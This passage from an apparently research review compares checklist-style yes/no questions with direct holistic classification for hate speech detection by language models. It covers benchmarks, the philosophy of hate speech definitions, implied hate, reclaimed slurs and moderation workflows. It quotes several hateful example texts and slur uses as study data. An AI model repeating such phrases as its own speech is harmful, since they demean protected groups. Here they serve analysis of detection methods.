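Flan-T5 did better with a definition on all three datasets, Mistral on two, and Llama on only one. The last figure in each cell is the best of 17 attempts on the same texts, so a team choosing a definition in advance would usually do worse.

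Extra detail in the definition of hate speech reduced the errors it addressed but could cause others. When the definition listed exceptions, Mistral's error rate on HateCheck's harmless texts that are easily mistaken for hate speech, such as abuse aimed at objects or professions, fell from 35% to 23%. But Mistral's overall macro-F1 on HateCheck was 0.76 with a definition that listed both protected characteristics and exceptions, and 0.79 with no definition.

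Definitions also barely reduced some errors. Llama 3 misclassified 94% of HateCheck texts that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. Goldzycher and Schneider had solved much the same problem on the same test suite by adding a separate question, even with an older and weaker model. Splitting the judgement into separate questions can therefore correct a specific error that a longer definition does not, at least on short, artificial examples in which the quotation marks are easy to find.

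### Splitting compared with examples and reasoning

In *Munich_Z@GermEval Shared Task 2025*, Ludwig and Altmann compared splitting with other ways of helping a model. GermEval is a series of competitions in processing German text. Entrants in this one had to sort tweets into four classes: calls to overthrow the government by force, agitation against the democratic order, legitimate criticism, and everything else. The task doesn't involve protected groups, so it doesn't cover hate speech in the sense used here, but it requires a similar judgement about where criticism ends.

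The study tested four prompts on 200 tweets, 50 from each class. The first described the classes. The second added eight examples with explained answers, and the third told the model to reason step by step. The fourth replaced the descriptions with three yes/no questions, asked in a single conversation: whether the tweet was negative about the state, whether it called for violence against state actors, and whether it called for other hostile acts or spread propaganda. A fixed rule turned the three answers into a class.

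| F1 | Phi-4 | Command R+ | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class descriptions | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Descriptions and examples | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Descriptions and step-by-step reasoning | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Three yes/no questions | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The yes/no questions worked better than the plain descriptions with all three models, but examples and step-by-step reasoning worked better still. All the prompts scored well below the competition's winner, which got 0.71, but on a different set of tweets, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

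The rule for combining the answers may have made the yes/no method perform worse. The published rule labels a tweet as agitation if it is negative about the state but calls for nothing, although the class descriptions count such a tweet as criticism. This is probably a misprint, because the method classified 59% of the criticism tweets correctly, which would be hard to do with the printed rule. If Ludwig and Altmann did use that rule, their result is weak evidence about whether splitting the task into yes/no questions helps.

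### Why xList-Hate and HateDecide disagree

In xList-Hate, the model received a scope note and worked examples with every checklist question, and a decision tree trained on thousands of labelled texts then weighed the answers. When the same model classified texts directly, it received no examples or labelled data. In the GermEval experiment, eight examples alone raised F1 by 0.09 to 0.26, so examples could account for a good part of xList-Hate's advantage.

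HateDecide removed most of these differences. It gave both methods the same definition and explanations, and gave neither worked examples or training labels. The remaining difference was that the checklist method judged the conditions separately, which hurt more often than it helped.

Labelled data may matter as much as the questions. When Paschalides and colleagues used 200 labelled texts to tune the threshold for direct classification, it usually did at least as well as component questions. But threshold tuning cannot fully explain xList-Hate's gains, because the checklist also improved the ranking of the texts, which moving a threshold does not change.

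A ranking can improve without any verdict changing, however. When a model gives its verdict directly, it is often almost certain, so most texts score close to 0 or 1. A tree produces more varied scores, because each leaf has its own percentage of hateful training texts. Suppose a model flags 80% of hateful texts and 30% of harmless ones, and gives every flagged text the same score. Its AUC is 0.75. Now suppose a tree flags exactly the same texts but sorts them into two leaves:

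| | Stronger leaf | Weaker leaf | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful texts | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Harmless texts | 5% | 25% | 70% |

The AUC rises to about 0.81, although every verdict, and therefore macro-F1, stays the same. This rise is about as large as xList-Hate's average gain on ETHOS and Stormfront. The better ranking would help a moderation team that reviews the worst posts first, but not one that needs only a yes or no. Girón and colleagues compare the methods only by AUC, so it is unclear how much of xList-Hate's gain would show up in the verdicts.

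The number of calls differs too. xList-Hate's ten questions overlap, so their answers can average out some of a model's mistakes. HateDecide's rules rely on only two or three answers, and one wrong "no" is often enough to make them miss a hateful text. Part of xList-Hate's gain might therefore come from asking many times rather than from asking about separate conditions. A simple test would be to ask the direct question ten times in different words and average the scores.

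The models also come from different generations. xList-Hate used fairly small general-purpose models, while HateDecide included two commercial models from 2026 that were already very accurate on some datasets. A strong model may take all the conditions into account without being asked about each one. But size alone does not explain the disagreement, because xList-Hate's largest single gain came from its largest model.

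Some models may also have seen the test data in training. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 had seen HateCheck, because it did best there with no definition. A model that has memorised a text's label can use it to answer the direct question, but it has not memorised answers to questions written later. Memorisation would therefore make a checklist look worse than it is. This could be one reason why component questions helped no model on HateCheck in HateDecide, but it is unlikely to be the main reason, because all eight xList-Hate models improved on the same test suite.

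HateDecide is the better evidence on whether splitting a judgement makes a model more accurate, and for most models it does not. xList-Hate makes a more practical comparison, between building a complete checklist system and simply asking a model for a verdict. The checklist system will probably give better rankings, but it needs labelled texts to train its tree. A team with those texts could also fine-tune a model, and fine-tuned models did better in most of xList-Hate's own comparisons. The case for the checklist therefore rests more on its steadiness across datasets and the reasons it records than on its accuracy.

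A more informative experiment would give both methods the same scope notes, examples and labelled texts, score the checklist with a fixed rule as well as a learned tree, and report both AUC and macro-F1. If the checklist still performed better, the improvement would be due to the questions themselves.

### Yes/no questions for judging text quality

Researchers who use language models to grade other models' writing have also tried replacing one overall score with a checklist. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, replaced a rating scale with yes/no questions and found that 12 models agreed with one another much more, though this doesn't necessarily mean they were more accurate. *Ask, Don’t Judge* describes BinEval, in which a model writes yes/no questions and then answers them independently, so that a developer can see why a text scored badly. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025),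 in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, used checklists only when a model's repeated judgements disagreed. This made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist when models picked the better of two answers, but no significant difference when they scored single answers from 1 to 5.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) is the closest parallel to HateDecide, and also gave both methods equally detailed instructions. The models judged how well a reference text supported an answer, either as a whole or claim by claim. On two datasets where the label depended on whether the answer was complete, judging it as a whole was more accurate for every model, since checking the claims an answer makes does not reveal what it leaves out. On 60 examples with looser labels, judging claim by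 claim was slightly better. *SESSE* (2026) found no significant difference between the two approaches for capable models, although its checklist needed about 282 calls per example.

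## What a fixed list of conditions leaves out

If a post is hateful in a way that no question on the checklist covers, a labeller can answer every question correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. Questions can be added, but the philosopher Alexander Brown (2017) argues in *What Is Hate Speech?* that no such list would ever be complete.

### Hate speech as a family of meanings

Brown distinguishes the legal concept of hate speech from the ordinary one. American legal scholars coined the term in the late 1980s, mainly for racist insults, but it has since spread to politics, journalism and popular culture. When Beyoncé's dancers dressed like Black Panthers at the 2016 Super Bowl, for example, some people called it hate speech. The argument is mainly about the ordinary concept.

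Brown first rejects the idea that hate speech must involve hatred, because people also attack a group out of contempt or disgust, or to gain acceptance from their friends. Marques disagrees in *Does hate speech express hate?*, arguing that hate speech is prejudicial because it expresses hatred. If Marques is right, hate speech has at least one necessary condition, but a checklist would need further questions to establish when a text expresses hatred.

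Other conditions hold for only some hate speech. Plenty of hate speech is not racist, plenty of it incites nobody, and some of it, such as a burning cross, uses no words. A definition could instead list alternatives, such as "insults or degrades or stereotypes or incites", just as "jade" means nephrite or jadeite. Brown objects that people keep applying the term to things that no list includes. They recognise these new cases without consulting a full list, so knowing what "hate speech" means cannot be a matter of knowing a list.

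Brown therefore treats hate speech as what Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family-resemblance concept. Wittgenstein's example was games such as chess, football and patience, which may have no single feature in common, though each resembles some of the others. People learn the word from clear examples and then judge whether a new case is similar enough. A slur shouted at a stranger has little in common with a politely worded petition to bar a racial group from public office, but both resemble a lecture on that group's inferiority. Like the slur, the lecture expresses contempt for a group, and like the petition, it treats the group's members as less than equal.

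Yet all three concern a group with a protected characteristic, as do most of Brown's examples. Brown also says that a verb meaning "to hate speak against" could properly apply only to such groups. Some people use the term more loosely, as when a *South Park* character objects to a speech about red-haired children, or when conservatives call attacks on their beliefs hate speech. But the argument is much stronger against a fixed list of attacks or characteristics than against requiring a protected target. This fits the comparison of ten definitions behind xList-Hate, in which Girón and colleagues read all ten as requiring such a target.

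### Stipulated definitions and flexible rules

A platform or legislature can reply that it does not need to capture the ordinary concept of hate speech, because it can define for itself what it bans. Brown largely agrees. Prosecutors, judges and juries must be able to "check off" the elements of a specific offence, and the public must be able to predict what is illegal. The argument therefore doesn't count against a checklist for one offence, such as incitement to hatred under EU law.

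A checklist can only establish whether a post meets the definition it is based on. If a post is not hate speech under Meta's checklist, it does not break Meta's rule, but the person it insults may still reasonably call it hate speech. Definitions also reflect what a service is for. Brown noted in 2017 that YouTube, where people post videos for anyone to watch, had a narrower definition than Facebook, where users could also send abuse to particular people.

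Another reply is that a checklist need not make any single condition necessary. Suppose a rule labels a text hateful if it has any two of four features. One text can qualify with the first two and another with the last two, even though they share none of these features. The decision tree that Girón and colleagues train is similarly flexible, since it need not require a protected target.

A flexible rule gets closer to family resemblance, but its list of features is still fixed. One of Brown's examples is a claim that German concentration camps had no gas chambers and that powerful Jews suppressed the proof. xList-Hate's question on scapegoating covers the conspiracy theory. The denial alone mentions no group and contains no insult or threat, and none of the ten questions covers denying atrocities. A model's answer to Q10 might still be that Jewish readers would feel demeaned, but if it isn't,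 reweighting the answers won't get the denial labelled as hate speech. The rule that Paschalides and colleagues wrote for the Dynamically Generated dataset does cover the denial of atrocities.

### Rules and standards

Legal theorists discuss a similar problem as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer describes a rule as a generalisation that serves some purpose. Because it generalises, it will cover some cases that it shouldn't, given that purpose, and miss some that it should. People who follow a rule accept some bad results in exchange for predictability and less discretion for whoever applies it.

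Suppose a checklist labels a post as hate speech when it has both a protected target and derogatory content. Read literally, this rule covers someone who repeats an insult in order to complain about it. It can also miss a post that praises majority-white neighbourhoods and says nothing derogatory about anyone else. A person judging the post as a whole can correct both errors. People deciding whether a rule was broken tend to forgive technical breaches, but nobody can predict exactly when they will.

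Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) adds that a rule is worth writing when the same situation comes up often, because someone has to work out its content in advance, whereas a standard leaves that work to whoever decides each case. On a large platform, common slurs and insults come up constantly, which favours a checklist. A checklist suits new code words less well, because they are rarer and may change before anyone has updated the questions.

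Checklists correspond only roughly to rules, and holistic labels only roughly to standards. An annotator who gives one overall answer after studying detailed guidelines is applying something close to a rule. xList-Hate's Q10, on whether a member of the group would "reasonably" feel attacked, is a standard inside a checklist. Such questions make a checklist more flexible, but they bring back the open-ended judgement it was supposed to replace.

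### Quotation, counterspeech and irony

People often repeat hateful words to report or condemn them. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) includes a post that strings together slurs in a mocking voice, then tells people who talk like that how messed up they are. Perspective API, an older and widely used tool for scoring abusive text, gave the post a high score for attacking people's identity, 0.62 above the share of annotators who wanted it reported when assuming its author belonged to the group concerned.

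An extra question can fix this case, such as xList-Hate's Q9 on whether the speaker seriously endorses the hateful message. A careful reader would answer no. But that answer protects the post only if the rule for combining answers gives it enough weight, and xList-Hate's published tree barely gave it enough for a song lyric with slurs. A project that wants to protect counterspeech reliably should require endorsement before labelling a text as hate speech, at least when the text quotes someone else.

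Making Q9 a requirement would cause problems with irony, because it treats joking as a reason to answer no. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) found that hate groups use irony to mask their views. Its dataset includes the tweet "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans", interpreted there as an attack on Disney for supposedly hiring only non-citizens or non-white people. A model that recognises the sarcasm but follows Q9 literally would exempt the tweet as a joke.

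Dropping the word "joking" would risk labelling satire that makes fun of racists as hate speech. It would be better to ask whom the joke invites readers to laugh at. That would separate satire from hateful jokes in many cases, but annotators would have to interpret the joke before answering. The Disney tweet would still be difficult, because a reader who didn't know that a hate group posted it could take it as a complaint about a company's use of cheap foreign labour.

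### Implied hate

ElSherief and colleagues built their dataset to study hate expressed through hints and coded language. They collected tweets from the accounts of prominent American hate groups between 2015 and 2017 and removed those with openly abusive words. Three crowdworkers labelled each remaining tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate. All three agreed on only 45.6% of tweets, although at least two agreed on 95.3%.

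Sorting the implicit tweets into types was too subtle a task for crowdworkers, so three research assistants did it instead. After several training sessions, they reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 on one batch and 0.55 on a later one. The table shows the categories before the researchers added extra examples of the rare ones. The last column is a judgement about which xList-Hate question comes closest to each category.

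| Type | Example | Share | Closest xList-Hate question |
|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist" | 35% | None |
| Incitement to violence | A tweet that identifies Hitler with Germany and says Germans will rise again | 28% | Q8, incitement, though it calls for no attack |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | A rhetorical request for Black people in Chicago to stop killing one another | 25% | Q3, slurs and stereotypes |
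| Inferiority | A remark that it is no coincidence that the best places to live are mostly white | 6% | Q2, derogatory content |
| Irony | The tweet about Disney | 3% | Q9, which exempts jokes |
| Threats and intimidation | A demand to end all non-white immigration | 1% | Q6, exclusion |

More than a third of these tweets express white grievance, which no question specifically covers. Q10 might flag some of them, since a Black reader could feel attacked by the example, but many people would call it a political opinion. The checklist could add a question about whether the text presents a majority group as the real victim of racism. But labellers who know nothing about the writer would also answer yes for ordinary arguments about affirmative action.

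Most of the other examples have a relevant question, but the labeller has to work out what the writer implied before answering it. ElSherief and colleagues had annotators write out each tweet's target and implied statement, in a form such as "immigrants commit crimes". Labellers could begin with that step and then answer the checklist's questions about the implied statement. A reviewer could then see whether two labellers had disagreed about what a post meant or about whether its meaning was hateful. But if a labeller reads too much into an innocent post at the first step, every later answer will be based on that mistake.

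Recent papers still describe implied hate as a weakness of automatic systems. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes it as far harder to detect than explicit hate, and uses a language model to write background information that might help a classifier. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4o often misread hateful metaphors. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) divides implied hate into shallow, targeted and context-dependent cases, and argues that no single method can suit all three.

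GPT-4o is several generations old, and newer models probably detect much more implicit hate. GPT-6 Sol's high macro-F1 on the Dynamically Generated dataset covers both open and implicit hate, so it does not show how well the model detects implicit hate alone.

### Meaning that depends on the conversation

"Send them all back" is a customer's advice under an article about faulty kettles but may be hate speech under an article about refugees. A labeller needs to see the article to tell the two apart, however many questions the checklist includes about the words themselves.

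Pérez, Luque and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection*, measured how much context helps. They collected Spanish-language replies to Argentinian news outlets' tweets about the COVID-19 pandemic, and trained classifiers with and without the news that people were replying to. Including the news raised macro-F1 by 4.2 percentage points for deciding whether a reply was hateful, and by 5.5 points for the more detailed task of identifying which characteristics the reply attacked and whether it called for action.

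Those models were much weaker than current ones, and the replies all responded directly to news, so the gains may differ with newer models or other kinds of posts. Pérez and colleagues review earlier work in which adding context did not significantly improve toxicity classifiers in general. A follow-up found gains on comments that people judged differently once they had seen the context. So context may make a large difference for a few posts and very little for most.

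Context also includes the audience. Brown points out that a swastika shown to sympathisers can stir up hatred, and one shown to Jewish people can be a threat. A checklist with separate questions for incitement and threats would record this difference if the labeller knew who was meant to see the symbol. A holistic labeller needs the same information, so missing context is no reason to prefer one method to the other. But without that context, a checklist's precise answers can look better founded than they are. A labeller who has seen only the text should be able to answer "cannot tell", which a strict yes/no format doesn't allow.

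### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes use a slur against that group among themselves, out of friendship or pride. xList-Hate notes in its scope note for Q3 that slurs are often inherently hateful "with few exceptions for reappropriation context", but it has no question about whether the writer belongs to the group.

Chance and colleagues studied how people judge posts containing slurs that their own communities have reclaimed. They chose 100 posts for each of three slurs, aimed at gay people, women and Black people. Six, nine and six annotators from the respective communities labelled the posts. The annotators could not see who had written a post, so they said whether they would want a moderation model to report it if the author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not.

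| Krippendorff's alpha | Anti-gay slur | Slur against women | Slur against Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Whom is the slur directed at? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Is it reclaimed, and in what way? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Report it if the author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it if the author is not? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Annotators agreed most about whether a use was derogatory. This is a narrower question than whether to report it, so the result mildly supports checklists. They agreed least about reclamation. Some could not imagine certain posts as reclaimed, and some found it hard to distinguish pride from camaraderie.

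For the slurs against gay and Black people, annotators were generally less willing to report a post if they assumed its author belonged to the group. A question about the author's identity would therefore be relevant, but it would not determine the verdict, because agreement stayed at 0.20 or below even when everyone assumed an in-group author.

Labellers would often be unable to tell whether a writer belongs to the group a slur targets. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that estimates from a tweet and the user's bio whether the writer is LGBTQ+, and uses that estimate to detect reclaimed slurs. On Italian and Spanish data, it did about as well as an ordinary BERT classifier without that step. A platform that adopted the method would also be guessing whether its users are LGBTQ+, which many people would consider worse than an occasional wrong label.

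Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight AI systems, four built for moderation and four general-purpose, on the same 300 posts. Cohen's kappa between each system and the majority of annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right on about 59% of the posts. Only two systems did better, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, though its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots.

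The added definitions raised F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two moderation systems, but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. For ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when the researchers added a sentence saying that reclaimed language does not break the policy. Chance and Chang attribute this to a general drop in the scores the model gave posts, which also made it more likely to miss real abuse. The average drop was 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the sentence may also have helped the model separate them a little.

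These systems are mostly one or more generations behind the best current models, which might do better. Nearly all the tested systems' kappas for the slur against Black people were negative, and Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language that Black communities have reclaimed. But when Chance and colleagues merged the two types of reclamation into one category, as this test did, the annotators' own alpha for that slur was −0.025. A majority vote among six people who agree no more than chance would predict is a poor gold label. The low kappas are therefore weak evidence of how well the models understood the posts, though a system that removes every reclaimed use is still a serious problem.

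### A disputed gold label

xList-Hate labelled the comment with a racial slur as hateful, but its gold label is "not hate". The writer uses a variant of the n-word, says that the people it refers to "be dirty as shit in real life", and swears to this on their own children. Girón and colleagues write that the gold label appears to be "a clear misannotation rather than a genuine conceptual disagreement".

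They may be right. Calling Black people dirty is an old racist insult, and the post contains no sign that the writer is quoting someone or disapproves. But another reading is plausible. In African American English, "be" can describe what people habitually do, Black speakers often use this form of the n-word to mean something like "guys", and "dirty" can mean underhand. On that reading, the writer is complaining that people are treacherous and swearing that it is true.

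The text alone doesn't show whether the post was hostile. A Black writer could have posted it as an ordinary complaint, and a white racist could have posted the same words as mockery. The model applied the hostile reading at several steps, answering that the word was a racial slur, that the speaker endorsed the insult, and that the slur together with "dirty" was dehumanising. All three answers depend on who is speaking and what "dirty" means, so they are not independent evidence, and if the model misjudged the speaker and the meaning, they repeat a single mistake.

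Q9 did not help, because it is about whether the speaker is serious, and someone who uses the word among friends may be entirely serious. It did help with the song lyric, because the model treated the lyric as a quotation. The checklist can therefore exempt a rapper's words, but it has no matching exemption for a fan who talks the same way.

The disagreement also affects Girón and colleagues' claim that their tree resists labelling mistakes. If the gold label is correct, the checklist's hateful verdict is a false alarm that it will repeat for similar posts. The Measuring Hate Speech dataset includes individual ratings and information about the annotators, so researchers could check who rated the post and how. If Black annotators rated it harmless, that would count against calling the label an obvious error, though it still wouldn't show who wrote the post.

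Two studies give reason to take the second reading seriously. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Annotators were less likely to call such a tweet offensive when the researchers told them about its dialect. Chance and colleagues found a related pattern in Perspective API, which in effect scored posts with the n-word as if the writer was not Black. Its scores differed by an average of 0.14 from the share of annotators who would report the post if they assumed the writer was not Black, and by 0.42 from the share who would report it if they assumed the writer was Black.

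A checklist can reproduce this bias if a slur counts as strong evidence on several questions. A scope note about dialect might reduce it, as it did for the annotators in 2019. Under this note, labellers should consider what the word means in the sentence, and leave the question open if both a hateful and a non-hateful reading are plausible. The note should not exempt all text in African American English, because people can imitate a dialect to mock its speakers.

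### Keeping disagreement in the data

Chance and colleagues argue that a dataset should preserve such disagreements instead of treating them as mistakes. For example, two annotators read a joke that women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One took it as a reference to Beyoncé, whose 2016 album was called *Lemonade*, and the other thought it was nonsense. They labelled its context differently because they had different knowledge, not because either was careless.

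A single gold label hides disagreement between annotators. If five of nine annotators call one post hateful and all nine call another hateful, a majority vote gives both posts the same label. A classifier trained on those labels cannot learn that the first post was contested. If it were trained on all nine answers, it could predict how divided people are likely to be. *Conceptual frontiers in the understanding of hate speech* allows for doubt in another way, by separating paradigmatic hate speech from a grey area and from speech that is not hateful.

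Including annotators from the targeted group does not eliminate the disagreement. In the slur study, all annotators for a given slur gave the same answer about reclamation on only 11% to 13% of posts, even when both types of reclamation were counted as one. A project that hired one Black annotator to represent Black opinion would therefore mostly record that person's opinion.

Chance and colleagues recruited 21 annotators through groups for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and gave them no training. The study cannot show how much disagreement there is in these communities generally, and they do not claim that it does. Some of the annotators' disagreement probably came from difficult questions and missing context. Clearer instructions might have reduced it, as detailed guidelines did in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. But the annotators were saying which posts they personally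 wanted a platform to report, and people can disagree about that even when they understand the question.

The practical objection is that enforcement needs one answer. A platform has to decide whether to leave a post online, and a court has to decide whether to convict. Users can also fairly expect to know in advance what the rules forbid, and to have the same rules apply to everyone. An outcome that depends on which annotators happened to see a post is arbitrary, even if their opinions were sincere.

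But a platform can keep all the annotators' answers and still reach one decision. It might, for example, remove a post only if at least seven of nine annotators consider it hateful. This makes explicit how much disagreement the platform tolerates, which a simple majority vote leaves implicit. The platform would still have to decide whether the opinions of the targeted group should count for more, and collecting more annotations would not settle that.

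Keeping the answers to each component question would also show why annotators disagree. If they disagree because some assume that the writer is Black and others do not, information about the writer could resolve the disagreement. If they all make the same assumption and still disagree about whether the post should stay up, someone has to make a policy decision.

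## Using checklists in content moderation

A platform that acts on a hate speech label may have to give the user a reason, handle an appeal and find out where its system goes wrong. A direct classification provides only the label for these tasks, while a checklist also provides the answer to each question.

### Reasons and appeals

Suppose a platform removes the post about refugees and bus timetables under a rule that requires a protected target and derogatory content. With direct classification, the platform can tell the user only that the post broke the hate speech rule, while with a checklist it can add that the post targets refugees and insults them. The user can then dispute one of these points, perhaps by arguing that refugees are not on the platform's list of protected groups, and the appeal reviewer knows which question to recheck.

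Reversing one checklist answer on appeal changes the verdict under some combining rules but not others. If a post is labelled hateful only when every answer is yes, one reversed answer is enough to restore it. With a learned decision tree, the verdict may stay the same. In the tree that Girón and colleagues published, the comment calling critics of the police "lunatics" was labelled hateful after a yes for scapegoating. If its writer appealed and got that answer changed to no, the comment would move to another leaf that is also labelled hateful.

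### Deciding what to review first

Component answers can also help a platform decide which posts its reviewers should see first. xList-Hate has separate questions for calls to exclude a group, threats, and direct calls for violence, so a platform could put posts marked yes for direct calls for violence at the top of the queue. The score from a direct classifier is less suitable because it measures the model's confidence that a post is hateful, so a crude insult may score higher than a veiled call to burn down a hostel.

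Models are worse at recognising what kind of attack a post makes than which group it targets. Paschalides and colleagues advise platforms to validate answers about the kind of attack before using them to escalate threats. Until a platform has done this, it would be safer to let a yes move a post up the review queue than to let a no move it down, since a wrong no could leave a real threat unread.

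### Do explanations make moderators faster?

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested explanations on 25 professional moderators from Snapchat, none of them new to the job. Each moderator judged 2,400 English posts from a public dataset, 800 in each of three settings:

- the post alone
- the post with a generic explanation, which was the part of the policy it supposedly broke
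- the post with a structured explanation, which highlighted the relevant words and labelled them as, for example, the target or a dehumanising comparison

For "immigrants are parasites", a generic explanation would be a standard sentence about dehumanising comparisons to insects, while a structured one would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as the comparison.

The researchers randomised the order of the settings and rotated the posts between them. To imitate an imperfect system, they made 10% of the posts harmless and attached wrong explanations to another 10%.

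| | Generic explanation | Structured explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 seconds (not significant) | −1.34 seconds |
| Moderators who became significantly faster | 5 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Moderators who became significantly slower | 7 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Moderators who consistently used the explanations | 2 of 25 | 15 of 25 |

Structured explanations saved moderators 7.4% of their time. At an average of 18.14 seconds per post, that is about 22 minutes per thousand posts. In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the structured explanations.

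All three moderators who became slower had seen the structured explanations in their first setting, when the posts were still unfamiliar. Of the 16 who saw the explanations later, seven became faster and none became slower. Practice may explain some of that improvement, but it can't easily explain the average gain, because each setting came first for about a third of the moderators.

Accuracy did not change significantly, even on hateful posts with wrong explanations. The result on those posts is weak evidence that explanations don't mislead people, because a moderator who believed the wrong explanation would still have correctly said that the post broke the policy. The harmless posts are a better test, and accuracy did not change significantly on those either.

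The study did not test a checklist. A bare "yes" to a question about dehumanisation is closer to the generic explanations, which saved no time, because both name a condition without showing which words meet it. The short justifications in xList-Hate are closer to the structured explanations when they quote the post. A platform that wants faster reviews should therefore have its model mark the words behind each "yes".

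Its model would also have to be right most of the time. Calabrese and colleagues used explanations written by people because the best published model for generating structured explanations had an F1 of about 0.53. Current models may do much better, but the 1.34-second saving was measured with explanations that were correct for 80% of posts.

### Finding out which answers are wrong

A checklist records which answer decided a verdict, but not whether that answer was correct. For example, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model in xList-Hate marked a comment as containing a "threat of sexual violence". The comment called a man a loser and asked why he didn't take a key and have sex with some woman, which most readers would probably call a crude insult. The verdict was "not hate", so the mistake did no harm in this case, but a user suspended for that reason would be right to object.

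A checklist's recorded answers determine the verdict, so "the system found a threat" is an accurate account of the procedure even when the post contains no threat. If a model gives a verdict first and explains it afterwards, the explanation may have little to do with how the model reached the verdict. Paschalides and colleagues conclude that answers to individual questions can help people review borderline cases, but that a platform should not treat them as proven grounds for a penalty or use them to replace human reviewers and an appeals process.

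Reviewers' overall verdicts can reveal some of a model's wrong checklist answers. Suppose a post counts as hateful only if the answers to three questions are all yes. If a reviewer applying this rule decides that a post is hateful, any "no" from the model must be wrong. If the reviewer decides that the post isn't hateful, at least one answer should be no, but the verdict doesn't show which. To find out which question causes the most false alarms, the platform needs people to answer each question separately.

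Successful appeals are a poor substitute for such labels. People whose posts stay up have no reason to appeal, so appeals reveal hardly any wrong "no" answers. A random sample of 400 tweets would include only about one hateful tweet at the rate Tonneau and colleagues found. A better sample would include many flagged posts and many that failed exactly one condition. If a model answers a question correctly on 80% of 400 such posts, the margin of error is about four percentage points.

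Labelling posts by the characteristic under attack can show which kinds of hate speech a moderation system misses most. In *Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering*, Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues (2023) at LinkedIn tested their question-based system on posts labelled this way. At a threshold where 95% of flagged posts were truly hate speech, the system found 92% of hate speech about race but only 75% of hate speech about sex or gender identity. A team could respond by collecting more examples of hate speech about sex or gender identity.

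In the same breakdown, an ordinary classifier found 83% and 69%. This kind of audit therefore depends more on human labels than on splitting the question. The checklist also shows whether the system missed a post because it failed to detect the hostility or failed to identify the group.

### Changing the policy

Platforms change their hate speech rules fairly often. Karg's *Would it stay up?* counts 29 versions across nine platforms from 2022 to 2026, ignoring changes only to wording or layout. That is about two substantive changes per platform. The texts come from the Platform Governance Archive, a collection of platforms' policies that covers 15 years of changes, according to the Alexander von Humboldt Institut für Internet und Gesellschaft's *From disinformation to hate speech* (2023).

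A platform that uses a checklist and a fixed rule can start protecting refugees from insults by editing a question or the rule. If it uses a model that reads the whole policy, it can edit the policy instead. A platform that relies on holistic human labels has to explain the new rule to its annotators and have them relabel old posts, because a stored "no" doesn't show whether a post was harmless or insulted refugees. It also has to retrain any classifier it trained on those labels.

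Storing the answer to each checklist question can reduce the work of changing a policy. If a platform keeps ten answers for each of 100,000 posts, it can change the rule that combines them without collecting new answers, because a program can recalculate every verdict. Changing one question requires 100,000 new answers instead of a million. The saving depends on how finely the checklist divides the policy. xList-Hate covers every protected characteristic in one question, so adding refugees means asking that question again for every post, whereas a checklist with a separate question for each characteristic only needs an extra question.

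Mullick and colleagues designed their system for such changes. They split a policy into themes, write a yes/no question for each, and combine the answers with a fixed rule. Their hate speech rule is:

hate speech = hateful AND (race OR ethnicity, national origin, religion or immigration status OR sex or gender identity OR disability OR sexual orientation OR caste)

The questions about characteristics only ask whether the content mentions them. Read literally, the rule would therefore catch "As a gay man, I hope everyone at the parking office drops dead", which is hateful and mentions sexual orientation but does not attack anyone for a protected characteristic. The researchers trained the model on labelled pairs of questions and posts, so it may have learned to answer no in such cases. The system still wrongly flagged 40% of 116 posts that were hateful but did not target a protected characteristic,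 compared with 71% for the ordinary classifier.

Mullick and colleagues tested a policy change only on commercial spam, on the grounds that hate speech policies are usually static, though Karg's count suggests otherwise. They trained the models on some types of banned product and then added questions about others. At 95% precision, the question-based system found 34% of the spam in the new categories, compared with 11% for the ordinary classifier. The edited policy took effect without retraining, but the question-based system missed about two-thirds of the newly banned posts. The test used BERT-type models, and a current language model would probably handle unfamiliar questions better.

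### Giving a model the whole policy

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a 9-billion-parameter model that reads a written policy and a post, then outputs a single 0 or 1 for whether the post falls under the policy. It also lets a platform change its policy by editing the text, but doesn't split the policy into questions.

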